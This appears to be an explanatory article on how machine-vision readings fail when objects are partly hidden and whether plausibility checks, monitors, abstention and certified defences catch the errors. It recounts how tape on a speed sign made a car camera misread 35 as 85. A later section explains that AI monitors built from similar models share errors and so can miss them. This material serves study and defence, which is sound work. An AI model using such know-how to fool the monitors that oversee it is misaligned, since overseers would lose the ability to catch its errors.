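# Partly hidden objects and machine vision: how readings fail and whether plausibility checks catch the errors

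## What partial occlusion is and what a plausibility check does

Machine vision is the use of software to get information from images, for example to name the objects in a photograph, read a road sign or number plate, or count the people in a queue. Partial occlusion occurs when something such as dirt, a branch or another object hides part of the target from the camera. The software has to work from what remains visible, and it usually still returns an answer. A plausibility check tests whether that answer fits known facts before anything acts on it.

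In a demonstration from February 2020, researchers at the security firm McAfee stuck about two inches of black electrical tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The camera in a 2016 Tesla, an EyeQ3 unit from the Israeli supplier Mobileye, read the sign as 85. When the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The camera read 85 in 25 of 43 runs, or 58 percent, according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020). Every time the camera misread the sign, the cruise control adopted the wrong speed.

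This is only partly a case of occlusion. The tape covered well under one percent of the sign's face, but it also added a black stroke, and an extra stroke in that spot is most of the difference between a 3 and an 8. Covering part of the sign probably didn't cause the error by itself, since McAfee's own laboratory classifier still read signs correctly when the researchers blocked part of them or put stickers in random places.

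The failure also involved an older generation of hardware. McAfee could not fool Mobileye's latest camera in a 2020 vehicle, though it called that testing very limited. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* gives the fullest account of Mobileye's reply. The company argued that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, that it had designed the system to support drivers, not replace them, and that autonomous vehicles would also use other data, such as crowdsourced maps. The claim about human drivers is doubtful. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not notice any alteration, which suggests they still read 35, but this evidence is anecdotal and did not come from a test on drivers. The point about maps is more relevant here, because comparing a sign with a map is a plausibility check.

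### From scene to action

This example has four steps. The scene is the sign with its tape. The reading is what the vision model outputs about the image, which is a number here but could be a label, a string of characters, a count or a position in other cases. A misread is a reading that differs from what is really there. The check compares the reading with something else, and the action is what the car then does with its speed. The car can't change the scene, but it can stop an error at any of the later steps.

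It can end at the reading, as it did with the 2020 camera.

A plausibility check can stop a misreading. Tesla's *Speed Assist* page in the Model S manual of that period describes one, in which the software compares the signs it detects with GPS data to determine the speed limit. McAfee's account does not mention this comparison. The car may have had no stored limit for the test road, or the software may have given priority to the sign. According to the same page, GPS can supply the limit of an adjacent road, such as a freeway beside a surface street, so the reference can be wrong even when the camera is right. A later version of the page lists outdated map data as a cause of error, along with concealed signs and dirty windshields.

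And it can end at the action. Tesla's *Model S Owner's Manual* from 2016 shows how much depends on small design choices there:

- The detected limit changed the cruising speed only when the driver pulled the lever.
- The highest speed a driver could set was 90 mph, so 85 fitted under the cap.
- The car adopted the detected limit only if it was higher than the current speed. A misread that was too low therefore did nothing to the cruising speed, while one that was too high went straight through.
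- On residential roads the steering assistant capped the speed at the detected limit plus 5 mph. A cap of that kind inherits the misread: with a reading of 85 it would sit at 90.

Other safeguards did not depend on the sign. Stumpf (2020) pointed out in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the cruise control slowed for a vehicle ahead whatever the posted limit. The driver could also brake, and ended the test by doing so.

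### How a model turns pixels into a reading

An image reaches the software as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A convolutional network passes small filters, often three pixels by three, across this grid. Each filter gives a large output where it finds its pattern, such as a dark horizontal edge. The next layer applies filters to those outputs, so it responds to larger arrangements, such as a corner or the closed loop of an 8. After many layers, the network produces a score for every label. A strip of tape on an object initially changes only a few neighboring values in the grid, but those changes carry into all the later outputs computed from them.

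A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mix of the others. The weights, called attention, depend on what the patches contain, so a patch showing a tiger's ear can draw mostly on other patches of tiger and very little on the leaves in front. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues plotted these weights for a photograph of a mostly hidden tiger and found roughly this pattern.

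A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. An image model, often a vision transformer, converts the picture into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside the question. The language model builds its answer piece by piece, each time computing a probability for every possible next piece. It doesn't need a fixed list of labels. Its answer depends on patterns in language as well as on the image, which can help or hurt when part of an object is hidden.

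A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to a reading. A classifier usually computes it from raw scores $z$ with the softmax formula, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which turns them into shares that add up to one. In an invented example, the taped sign gets raw scores of 3 for "85", 2 for "35" and 0 for "45". The shares are then about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the classifier outputs 85 with 71 percent confidence. The shares always add up to one, whatever the image contains, so even a sign under a layer of snow gets a top label.

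A classifier's confidence score can be read as its chance of being right only if someone has compared such scores with outcomes. McAfee shows its laboratory classifier correctly reading a 35 mph sign with 95.93 percent confidence, but without such a comparison, that figure can't be taken to mean "right about 96 times in 100." *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012), which gives the rules of an object recognition competition, required only that a larger number signify greater confidence.

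### Kinds of occlusion

The usual measure of severity is the hidden share of the object's area. *LibERO-Occ* (2026), a set of robot tasks with obstructed views, defines it as $(A_{\rm full} - A_{\rm visible})/A_{\rm full}$, so 0.4 means two fifths of the object is hidden. However, Gilroy (2021) argues in *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification Using Keypoint Detection* that pedestrian benchmarks define severity very differently and with much subjective judgement, which makes "heavy occlusion" hard to compare across benchmarks.

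The amount of area hidden also doesn't indicate which part is missing. If the left half of an 8 is covered, the visible half could belong to a 3. Covering the right half hides the same area, but the visible left half rules out a 3. Inferring the hidden part from the visible part is called amodal completion, and it sometimes has more than one reasonable answer.

The shape of the cover matters too. A parked van hides a pedestrian's legs behind one solid block, while a fence or hedge leaves the target visible through scattered gaps, which Kassaw and colleagues call diffuse occlusion. They measure it as the average proportion of a covering pixel's neighbours that are not covering pixels. This is near one for isolated dots and near zero for a large block. When the same area was hidden, their best model fell further behind human observers with diffuse cover than with solid cover. They suspect this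 is because a transformer divides an image into patches, and pieces of cover smaller than a patch affect nearly all of them, whereas a large block hides some patches completely and leaves the others clear.

Something similar happens when the cover cuts the object into pieces. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, on partly hidden objects. CLIP named 34.00 percent of them correctly when the visible part was in one piece and 21.10 percent when it was in several. The two figures come from different test sets, so fragmentation may not account for the whole gap.

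An object is truncated when the edge of the image cuts it off, as in a portrait from the waist up. Everingham and Winn had annotators mark truncation separately from occlusion by another object. Annotators also marked an object "difficult" if a person could identify it only with substantial use of context, and the competition left these objects out of the scoring. A model could therefore score well without handling the cases where context matters most.

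Unlike dirt on a sign, dirt on the lens stays at the same place in the image while the scene moves, and it affects every object that passes behind it. *WoodScape* (2019), a collection of driving images, separates opaque soiling, typically mud or dust, from transparent soiling, typically water or ice, though it notes that water often produces opaque regions too. Mud can block a camera completely, but a cleaning system can remove it (*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, 2022), which a car cannot do for mud on a sign.

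Blur smears detail over the whole target, while occlusion hides part of it and leaves the rest sharp. The two often occur together, so Kassaw and colleagues filtered out blurred and very small images before comparing models with people. Otherwise they could not have told whether blur or occlusion caused an error.

Occlusion only hides true evidence, whereas deliberate alteration can also add false evidence. The McAfee tape did some of both. The effect doesn't depend on intent, though, since a twig across the same 3 might add the same stroke by accident.

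### Plausibility checks and their errors

A plausibility check compares a reading with other information to judge whether it could be right. A pharmacist runs one when they read "500 tablets a day" on a smudged prescription, compare it with what a patient could safely take, and ring the doctor. For a speed limit, the comparison might be with a legal maximum, a map, or a prior, which is how probable a reading is from context alone, before considering the image. On a residential street the prior for 85 mph is close to zero, and probability theory has an exact rule for weighing it against the image. A consistency check is a plausibility check that compares the reading with other readings, from earlier moments, other sensors or another model. A monitor is a component that runs beside a vision model and flags or blocks suspect readings.

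A check can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a correct reading that the check rejects, as when a spell-checker underlines a correctly spelled surname. A missed error is a misread that the check lets through, as when the spell-checker accepts "form" where the writer meant "from".

A plausibility check on speed signs can reject correct readings and miss wrong ones. A rule that rejects every reading of 85 would have caught the misreading of the taped sign. It would also reject correct readings on about 41 miles of Texas highway, where the posted limit is 85 mph, the highest in the United States, according to the Star-Telegram. McAfee also got its laboratory classifier to read a 35 mph sign as 45. No rule about legal limits would exclude 45, though an up-to-date map might. A plausibility check can catch only errors that look out of place compared with the information it uses.

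A stricter check generally catches more misreads but also rejects more correct readings. When misreads are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the misreads caught. For example, if 10 of 1,000 readings are misreads, a check that catches 7 of them and rejects 2 percent of the correct readings will reject about 27 readings, about 20 of them correct.

The remaining option is to abstain, which means declining to give a reading when the visible evidence is too weak. A cashier abstains by asking a colleague about a price too smeared to read. Tesla's older manual describes a mild form, in which the car dims the displayed speed limit and stops giving speeding warnings when the software is uncertain of the limit. For dirty lenses, *SoilingNet* (2019) describes responses ranging from cleaning the lens to lowering the confidence of the output to switching off the vision algorithms. Abstention would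 probably not have helped against the tape, because the tape left a complete digit in plain view.

### What each kind of evidence can show

If two signs look identical in their visible parts, no model can tell them apart from the pixels. We can establish this limit from theory, but not how often it arises on a real road.

Controlled experiments on models can isolate the effect of occlusion, because the researcher hides part of an object and changes nothing else. Even an ideal observer might lose some accuracy when information disappears, so Kassaw and colleagues measured people on the same images for comparison. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) concluded that coping with plain masks does not imply coping with real-world occlusion. Results on models also may not hold for finished products. When Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024),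 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign alterations on four recent models of car, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect.

In controlled experiments, researchers know the truth for every image, so they can count both a check's false alarms and the errors it misses. But they also choose which errors to include, and absurd misreadings will make almost any check look better than it is.

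Road tests cover the whole chain from scene to action, but usually with few runs. McAfee's result of 25 out of 43 runs is compatible with an underlying rate from about 43 to 72 percent, even if the runs are treated as independent. The researchers had also picked that piece of tape because it worked, so the figure doesn't measure how often production cars misread speed limits in ordinary driving.

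Operating records from plate readers and traffic cameras reflect real dirt and real weather, and they cover more cases than any experiment can. But a misread tends to be recorded only when somebody notices or disputes it, so missed errors are the most likely to be absent. Accident investigators can trace a single error in great detail through the reading, the check and the action. Because they start from events that ended badly, their findings cannot show how often the same misread caused no harm.

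## Theory: what can be inferred from a partly hidden object and which errors a check can catch

Bayes' rule combines a prior with the evidence in an image. For a candidate reading $r$, visible pixels $v$ and context $c$, such as the type of road,

$$P(r \mid v, c) \propto P(v \mid r, c)\,P(r \mid c).$$

The last factor is the prior, and the one before it is the likelihood, the probability of getting exactly these pixels if $r$ were true. Multiplying the two for every candidate and scaling the products to add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each reading given both image and context. The scaling divides every product by the same number, so anyone who only wants the best guess can skip it, as the psychology textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* (Sinauer) points out.

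Psychologists use the same rule to describe human sight. *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004) lists occlusion, background clutter and lighting among the reasons the image of an object is ambiguous.

### A digit with its left half hidden

Suppose mud covers the left half of the first digit on a speed limit sign in km/h. The visible half fits a 3 and an 8 equally well and rules out every other digit, so the sign shows either 30 or 80. The priors below are invented. In each row, the remaining prior probability is for speed limits that the visible half rules out.

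| Road | Prior for 30 | Prior for 80 | Posterior for 30 | Posterior for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town street | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Motorway | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The likelihoods are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior depends only on the ratio of the priors. On the town street, the posterior probability of 30 is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.005), or about 99 percent. On a motorway, the same pixels give a 98 percent probability of 80.

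This assumes that the mud is equally likely to land on either digit. If vandals only covered 3s, the cover would be evidence for a 3. Models that handle occlusion explicitly often make a similar simplification. *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (2019) assigns each position in the image to either the object or a background model with no spatial structure.

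Suppose a trace of the digit's left edge now shows, and the visible pixels are 20 times as probable under an 8 as under a 3. The prior odds on the town street are 100 to 1 for 30, so the posterior odds are still 5 to 1 for 30. The answer would change only if the pixels were more than 100 times as probable under an 8. Even a reader that uses the evidence perfectly will therefore misread a real 80 sign on that street, such as one that a road crew put up by mistake.

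### Why occlusion must cost some accuracy

When a 3 and an 8 leave the same visible pixels, any reader gets one of them wrong. The best policy on the motorway is to always answer 80, which still fails on 2 percent of these half-covered signs. Statisticians call this lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error, and more training data can't reduce it.

*Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* gives the example of a lower-case "l" and the numeral "1", which have the same shape in many fonts. A classifier can't tell them apart by shape in those fonts and has to use context. When classes do differ but the chosen measurements don't capture the difference, better measurements help. For a half-covered sign, that could mean a second photograph from another angle.

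Hiding pixels can never help an ideal observer, because an observer with the full view could always ignore part of it. It does no harm when the visible part is already enough to identify the object, as the left half of an 8 is. A real model is not ideal and might even improve when a cover happens to hide a misleading background.

*Dynamic Object Comprehension* (2022) argues that when an image holds too little information to identify an object, a correct label is a matter of chance and should not count as a success. That seems right for a benchmark of isolated pictures, but it is too strict when there is context, since a reader that uses the motorway as context to answer 80 is right 98 percent of the time.

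### Average case and worst case

If a strip of tape could sit in 100 positions on a sign, and a model reads the sign correctly in 98 of them, the model's average-case accuracy is 98 percent. It still fails in the worst case, because someone who knows the two bad positions can put the tape in one of them.

The right measure depends on how the object came to be covered. Where mud lands has nothing to do with the model, so the average is the natural measure. A person with tape can search for a bad position, as McAfee did, so the worst case matters. A branch has features of both, because it grows into place by accident but stays there, and every passing car with the same camera software may make the same error.

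Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call average-case training accurate but brittle and worst-case training overly conservative. As a compromise, they propose training a model to withstand most alterations of an image instead of all of them. This approach suits accidental alterations, such as mud, better than deliberate ones, such as vandalism.

Demanding worst-case robustness can lower accuracy even in principle. Suppose one sticker turns a picture of a 3 into some ambiguous picture, and another sticker turns a picture of an 8 into the same one. A classifier can give the ambiguous picture only one label, so if no sticker can change its answers, it must give both clean digits that same label and get at least one wrong. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculated this kind of limit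 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. By their calculation, no classifier can exceed 67.49 percent accuracy with proven robustness, and the best methods had reached 62.84 percent by 2023. They studied adversarial alterations, not dirt, so the figure does not carry over to muddy signs.

### Proving that a cover cannot change a reading

Testing a model with a mask in many positions can find failures but can't rule them out, because the model might still fail with a mask that has another color or sits between two pixels. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that tries to prove that a given network gives a given image the same label wherever a rectangular mask of fixed size is placed.

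The tool represents the mask as a few layers of artificial neurons in front of the network. These layers take the mask's position and color as input and produce the covered image, so the combined network gives a label for any possible covering. A solver called Marabou then searches for a position and color that change the label. It finds an example of such a misread, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

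Guo and colleagues verified simple fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, the units that make a network's behavior nonlinear. Networks in practical use have far more. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST and German traffic signs. The masks ranged from one pixel to 10 by 10 pixels, which is about 13 percent of an MNIST image. On a 32-core workstation, verifying one image typically took a few seconds to a few minutes. For the largest digit network and masks of a single color, the average was 182 to 288 seconds, depending on mask size. A more direct encoding of the same problem timed out on both large networks.

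Provable robustness fell quickly as the masks grew larger and the allowed brightness shifts increased. With a 2-by-2 mask that could shift each pixel by up to 5 percent of the brightness range, a medium-sized digit network was provably robust on 28 of 30 images. With a 5-by-5 mask and shifts of up to 40 percent, it was provably robust on 8. Even a 40 percent shift is closer to a smudge than to black tape on a white sign. In one example, a 5-by-5 alteration of this kind makes a network label a 70 km/h sign as a 30 km/h sign.

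This is hard to scale up because, as Guo and colleagues proved, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even if the mask has only one color. No method can solve it in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found an exception for simpler networks whose units output only +1 or −1. If the mask has a single color $c$, the input to each unit in the first layer is a straight-line function of $c$, so the unit's output flips at most once as $c$ increases. A first layer of 500 units therefore splits the range of colors into at most 501 intervals, and later layers add no new boundaries. Testing one color per interval, for each position of the mask, settles the question in polynomial time. If every covered pixel can vary separately, the problem is NP-complete again. The proof of this uses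 a mask that covers the whole image, so it does not show that the problem is hard for small masks.

Another family of methods proves robustness for full-sized photographs by adding masks on purpose. PatchCleanser, a defense from 2022, assumes that one rectangular patch of known maximum size may be somewhere in the picture and may contain anything at all. It uses a set of masks that is complete in the sense that at least one of them hides the patch entirely, wherever it is. Suppose the classifier reads the clean picture correctly under every pair of these masks. Then:

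- On the patched picture, the copy whose mask hides the patch gets the right label, and it keeps that label whichever mask is added.
- A copy that still shows the patch may get a wrong label, but one of the added masks will hide the patch and restore the right one.

A wrong label therefore changes under at least one second mask, while the right label can stay the same under all of them. The drawback is the number of mask pairs. If the picture is 224 pixels wide, the patch 32 and each mask 64, 49 masks are enough, but they form 1,176 pairs.

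*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vision transformer with PatchCleanser reaches 66.4 percent proven accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection, for patches covering 1 percent of the pixels, and 59.0 percent for patches covering 3 percent. For the same two sizes, it reports 77.6 and 74.0 percent for its own method, which uses a single round of masks, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks. However, its voting rule appears to have a gap. At least $k$ masks hide the patch, and when the masked copies disagree, the rule returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times. A patch that pushed exactly $k$ of the other copies to the same wrong label would seem to satisfy that rule too, so the PatchCleanser figures look safer to rely on.

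These percentages are for clean test pictures, to which a patch might later be added, but a camera on the road may take a picture that already contains one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved that the earlier masking methods can never certify a picture whose patch has changed its label. Those methods require every masked copy to get the same label as the picture itself, but the copy that hides the patch gets the original label. Their alternative applies up to four masks at once and certifies 35.1 percent of such pictures on ImageNet at a patch size of 16 pixels.

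All of these proofs show that a reading is stable, meaning that a cover of a given size cannot change it, but they don't show that the reading is correct.

### When to give no reading

Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Let an error have a loss of 1, a correct reading 0 and an abstention $c$. If the most probable reading has posterior probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the best policy is to answer when $1-p$ is below $c$ and otherwise to abstain. This is Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces to a 1957 work by C.-K. Chow on character recognition.

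With $c = 0.05$, the rule allows an answer for the half-covered sign on the town street, where the chance of error is 1 percent, and on the motorway, where it is 2 percent. If the road type is unknown and the two readings are equally probable, the chance of error is 50 percent and the rule requires an abstention. Context can therefore affect whether to answer as well as which answer to give.

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines the two quantities that describe such a policy. Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer, and risk is the average error among those cases. Plotting risk against coverage gives a curve. In an invented example, a system reads 1,000 signs and misreads 0.5 percent of the 800 clear ones, 10 percent of the 150 partly covered ones, and 50 percent of the 50 mostly covered ones.

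| Signs answered | Coverage | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 44 | 4.4% |
| Clear and partly covered | 95% | 19 | 2.0% |
| Clear only | 80% | 4 | 0.5% |

Leaving out the worst 5 percent of signs removes more than half of the errors. Leaving out more signs removes another 15 errors but also discards 135 correct readings. Under Chow's rule, this is worthwhile if an abstention is less than a tenth as bad as an error.

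The curve is this steep only if the abstention score ranks the doubtful signs last. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that the best possible score compares how probable the input is among correctly read cases with how probable it is among misread ones. Any score that sorts the cases in the same order gives the same curve, though exact probabilities still matter for setting the threshold.

Real scores fall short of this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes the shortfall to true ambiguity, models too limited to represent the best rule, scores that sort the cases badly, and noise from finite samples. Bad sorting is the most relevant here because it means that some misreads come with high confidence. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, shows how this can happen in vision-language models. He blurred the part of the picture that a question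 was about and found that the output of six models barely changed on 40 to 97 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the test. Covering the region instead gave almost the same result on the one model for which he reports the comparison. In six example cases, three of the models all gave wrong answers with more than 99 percent confidence. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that such confident errors exist but not how common they are.

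### What a check achieves

Three rates determine the effect of a check. The reader's error rate $e$ is the share of readings that are misreads, the detection rate $d$ is the share of misreads that the check rejects, and the false alarm rate $a$ is the share of correct readings that it rejects. Out of all readings, the check then

- stops $ed$ misreads,
- misses $e(1-d)$ misreads,
- rejects $(1-e)a$ correct readings.

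The error rate among the readings that pass is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

In the earlier example, with $e$ = 1 percent, $d$ = 70 percent and $a$ = 2 percent, this comes to 0.31 percent, so the check cuts the error rate by about two thirds. At least half of the rejected readings would be misreads only if $a$ were 0.7 percent or less.

If $d$ equals $a$, the formula reduces to $e$. Such a check rejects misreads and correct readings at the same rate, so it discards readings without making the rest more reliable. A high detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

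Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, extend this to errors of unequal weight. Weighting matters because misreading 30 as 80 is more dangerous than misreading 80 as 70. They measure the hazard that a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the loss of useful operation. The first two add up to the hazard of the reader without a monitor. Their measures also account for false alarms that create danger, which simple counts of accepted errors leave out. For example, a car could brake hard because a check rejected a correct reading.

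### Rare targets

Suppose a roadside camera that looks for drivers without a seat belt is right 98 percent of the time, both for drivers who are wearing one and for drivers who are not. If 50 of 10,000 drivers are unbelted, the camera correctly flags 49 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,950 belted drivers, or 199, perhaps because a coat hides the strap. Of the 248 alerts, 199 are wrong, or about 80 percent.

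The camera is as accurate as before, but belted drivers are now so much more common that the 2 percent flagged by mistake outnumber the unbelted drivers it catches. To make half of the alerts correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent, roughly the share of unbelted drivers. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. Axelsson (1999) applied it to software that detects break-ins on computer networks and concluded that the limiting factor was the false alarm rate rather than the detection rate. Under his assumptions, the false alarm rate had to be around 1 in 100,000.

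Plate readers that search for wanted vehicles differ in that a misread plate raises an alert only if the wrong characters happen to match an entry on the list. The share of alerts that are wrong therefore depends on the length of the list as well as on the reader. Police and court records contain some measured rates.

### Errors that two readers share

One check is to have a second model read the same image and to reject the reading if the two disagree. The check's value depends on whether the models fail on the same images. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that each model misreads 100 of 1,000 images and that when both misread an image, they give the same wrong answer.

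| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader right** | 810 if independent, 880 if errors overlap | 90 if independent, 20 if errors overlap |
| **Reader wrong** | 90 if independent, 20 if errors overlap | 10 if independent, 80 if errors overlap |

The comparison catches 90 of the reader's 100 misreads if the two models' errors are independent, but only 20 if the errors overlap, even though each model is equally accurate in both cases. False alarms also drop from 90 to 20. An operator who sees few disagreements might therefore conclude that both models are working well when they are making the same mistakes.

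Independent failures are hard to achieve, even deliberately. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested for them in conventional software. Programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements, and each version went through a million tests. The versions failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, as the engineer Ganssle recounts.

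Language models also tend to make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. These were text questions, so the numbers may not hold for images. Zhang's results suggest a similar pattern for images, since different vision-language models tended to ignore the picture on the same questions.

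Better models may thus be worse at checking each other than their accuracy suggests, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns. But a more accurate second model also makes fewer errors in total, so the net effect could go either way. It depends on how often the second model is right about the images that the first model gets wrong.

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires a learned component and its monitor to be sufficiently independent, and it requires an analysis of causes that could make both fail at once. Mud covering part of a sign is one such cause. It can mislead two models that use the same camera, but it does not affect a map. With three or more sources, the pattern of disagreement can sometimes also indicate which one is faulty.

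### Plausible and implausible misreads

A check that relies on context alone rejects a reading when its prior falls below some threshold. It can therefore catch misreads that are implausible where they occur, like an 80 on the town street, but not plausible ones. If a model reads a muddy 50 as 30 on the same street, the check accepts the reading because 30 has a high prior there.

With a threshold of 1 percent, the check also rejects a real 80 sign on that street. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 percent lets the real 80 through, but also every 30 that the model misreads as 80. No threshold can separate the two, because both are readings of 80 on the same street and so have the same prior. Separating them requires further evidence about that particular sign, such as a closer look or an up-to-date map.

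How many errors such a check can catch also depends on how the reader makes them. A reader that ignores context may misread a sign as almost anything, so many of its errors will look absurd. A reader that relies on context tends to replace what it can't see with what is usual, and a context check is worst at catching the resulting errors because they look normal. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a category for this, "prior bias", in which a model gives an answer that fits the statistics of the scene regardless of what the image contains.

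Applying the same context twice can do harm. Suppose the 80 sign on the town street is nearly clear, so the pixels favor 80 by 1,000 to 1. The prior, based on the type of road, favors 30 by 100 to 1, and a reader that combines the two correctly arrives at 10 to 1 for 80. If a check then counts the type of road again, the result is 10 to 1 for 30, and the check rejects a reading that is probably right. If a reader already makes full use of the context, a check can help only by adding information the reader did not have.

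Unusual readings can matter more than ordinary ones. A motorway might have a 30 limit because workers are standing in the next lane. If mud covers the left half of the 3, a reader that relies on motorway priors reports 80, and a check based on the same priors accepts the error.

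## Experiments that hide part of an object

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) ran an influential experiment called PatchDrop in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into a grid of 14 by 14 squares, turned some of the squares black, and had models choose among 1,000 labels.

They picked the squares in three ways:

- At random, averaging the results of five runs.
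- By importance. A separate transformer called DINO, which had learned without labels, showed where the main object was, and the squares that held most of it went first.
- By unimportance, so that the background went first.

When an experiment chooses which squares to black out by their importance, the number of black squares is a poor measure of how much information is lost, because a tenth of the pixels can hold half of the information about the object.

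DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, still labeled 70 percent of the photographs correctly when half of the squares were removed at random. ResNet50, a convolutional network of almost the same size, got 0.1 percent, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 labels. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, got 37 percent with nine tenths of the picture missing. Transformers also remained more accurate than convolutional networks when squares were removed because they were important or because they were unimportant.

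A possible explanation is that attention lets a transformer give the black patches little weight, while a convolutional network carries their effect through every layer. Naseer and colleagues averaged DeiT-B's attention over the whole image set and found that early layers attended to all areas, while deeper layers concentrated on the visible ones. They also compared each model's final internal description of the full picture with its description of the same picture with squares removed. With half the picture removed, the correlation between the two was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet50.

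### Why black squares favor some models

I would not expect so stark a contrast with real cover, for several reasons.

The masks followed the grid that the transformers use to divide a picture into patches, so every patch was either intact or completely black, whereas mud can cover part of a patch.

The color of the masks also affects how well networks recognize objects. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew lines across objects in black, in a color from the object or in a color from the surrounding scene. Older convolutional networks, including ResNet, did worst with the black lines and best with the scene colors. Two of the three transformers, ViT and MaxViT, did worst with the scene colors, though the differences were small. Black squares are therefore an especially hard test for older convolutional networks,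 the kind that failed PatchDrop.

Attention doesn't guarantee accuracy under black masks either. When Kassaw and colleagues placed black boxes over up to half of an object, the accuracy of ViT-B, a plain vision transformer, fell from 80.0 to 36.7 percent, while ResNet-50's fell only from 79.3 to 75.5 percent. This is the reverse of the PatchDrop result. Two other transformers, DeiT and Swin, lost almost no accuracy, so ViT-B's large drop may be due to how this particular model was trained.

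Some evidence also suggests that transformers do not simply ignore the cover. King and colleagues mapped which regions contributed most to a model's answer. In the final layer of a ViT, 65 percent of the strongest activations fell on the black lines, compared with 50 percent for a ResNet. But they consider their measure less informative for ViT than for ResNet, and the comparison covers only pictures that the model labeled correctly under every condition, 71 for ViT and 18 for ResNet.

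### Real cover and human observers

The Image Recognition Under Occlusion dataset (IRUO) uses real obstructions instead of the black squares. Kassaw and colleagues cut about 88,000 pictures of single objects out of videos. The objects belong to 23 classes, including parrots, zebras and fish, and each picture has one of three occlusion levels: nothing hidden, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. No individual object appears in both the training and the test pictures. All the models had already been trained on ImageNet and were trained further only on IRUO pictures with nothing hidden.

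For the comparison with people, the researchers selected 552 test pictures, eight for each class at each level, excluding blurred and very small ones. Twenty people labeled 200 pictures each by answering a series of questions, starting with ones like "Is an animal present?", so that they didn't have to remember 23 labels. The researchers then dropped the two participants who did worst relative to others on the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

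| Observer | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin-B with Mixup (transformer) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 84.2 | 78.3 | 72.3 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 67.4 | 66.3 | 61.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
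| CompositionalNet (built for occlusion) | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |

The best model did almost as well as people even when most of the object was hidden. The gap of 2.8 points equals about five of the 184 pictures at that level, so a different sample could easily widen or erase it.

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls at about the same rate for every model, and that a model's accuracy on clear pictures therefore predicts its rank on covered ones. The rates are roughly equal in percentage points, but the better models are somewhat more robust when the loss is measured as a share of accuracy on clear pictures. At the heaviest level of covering, VGG-16 lost 27 percent of that accuracy, Swin-B with Mixup lost 18 percent and people lost 16 percent.

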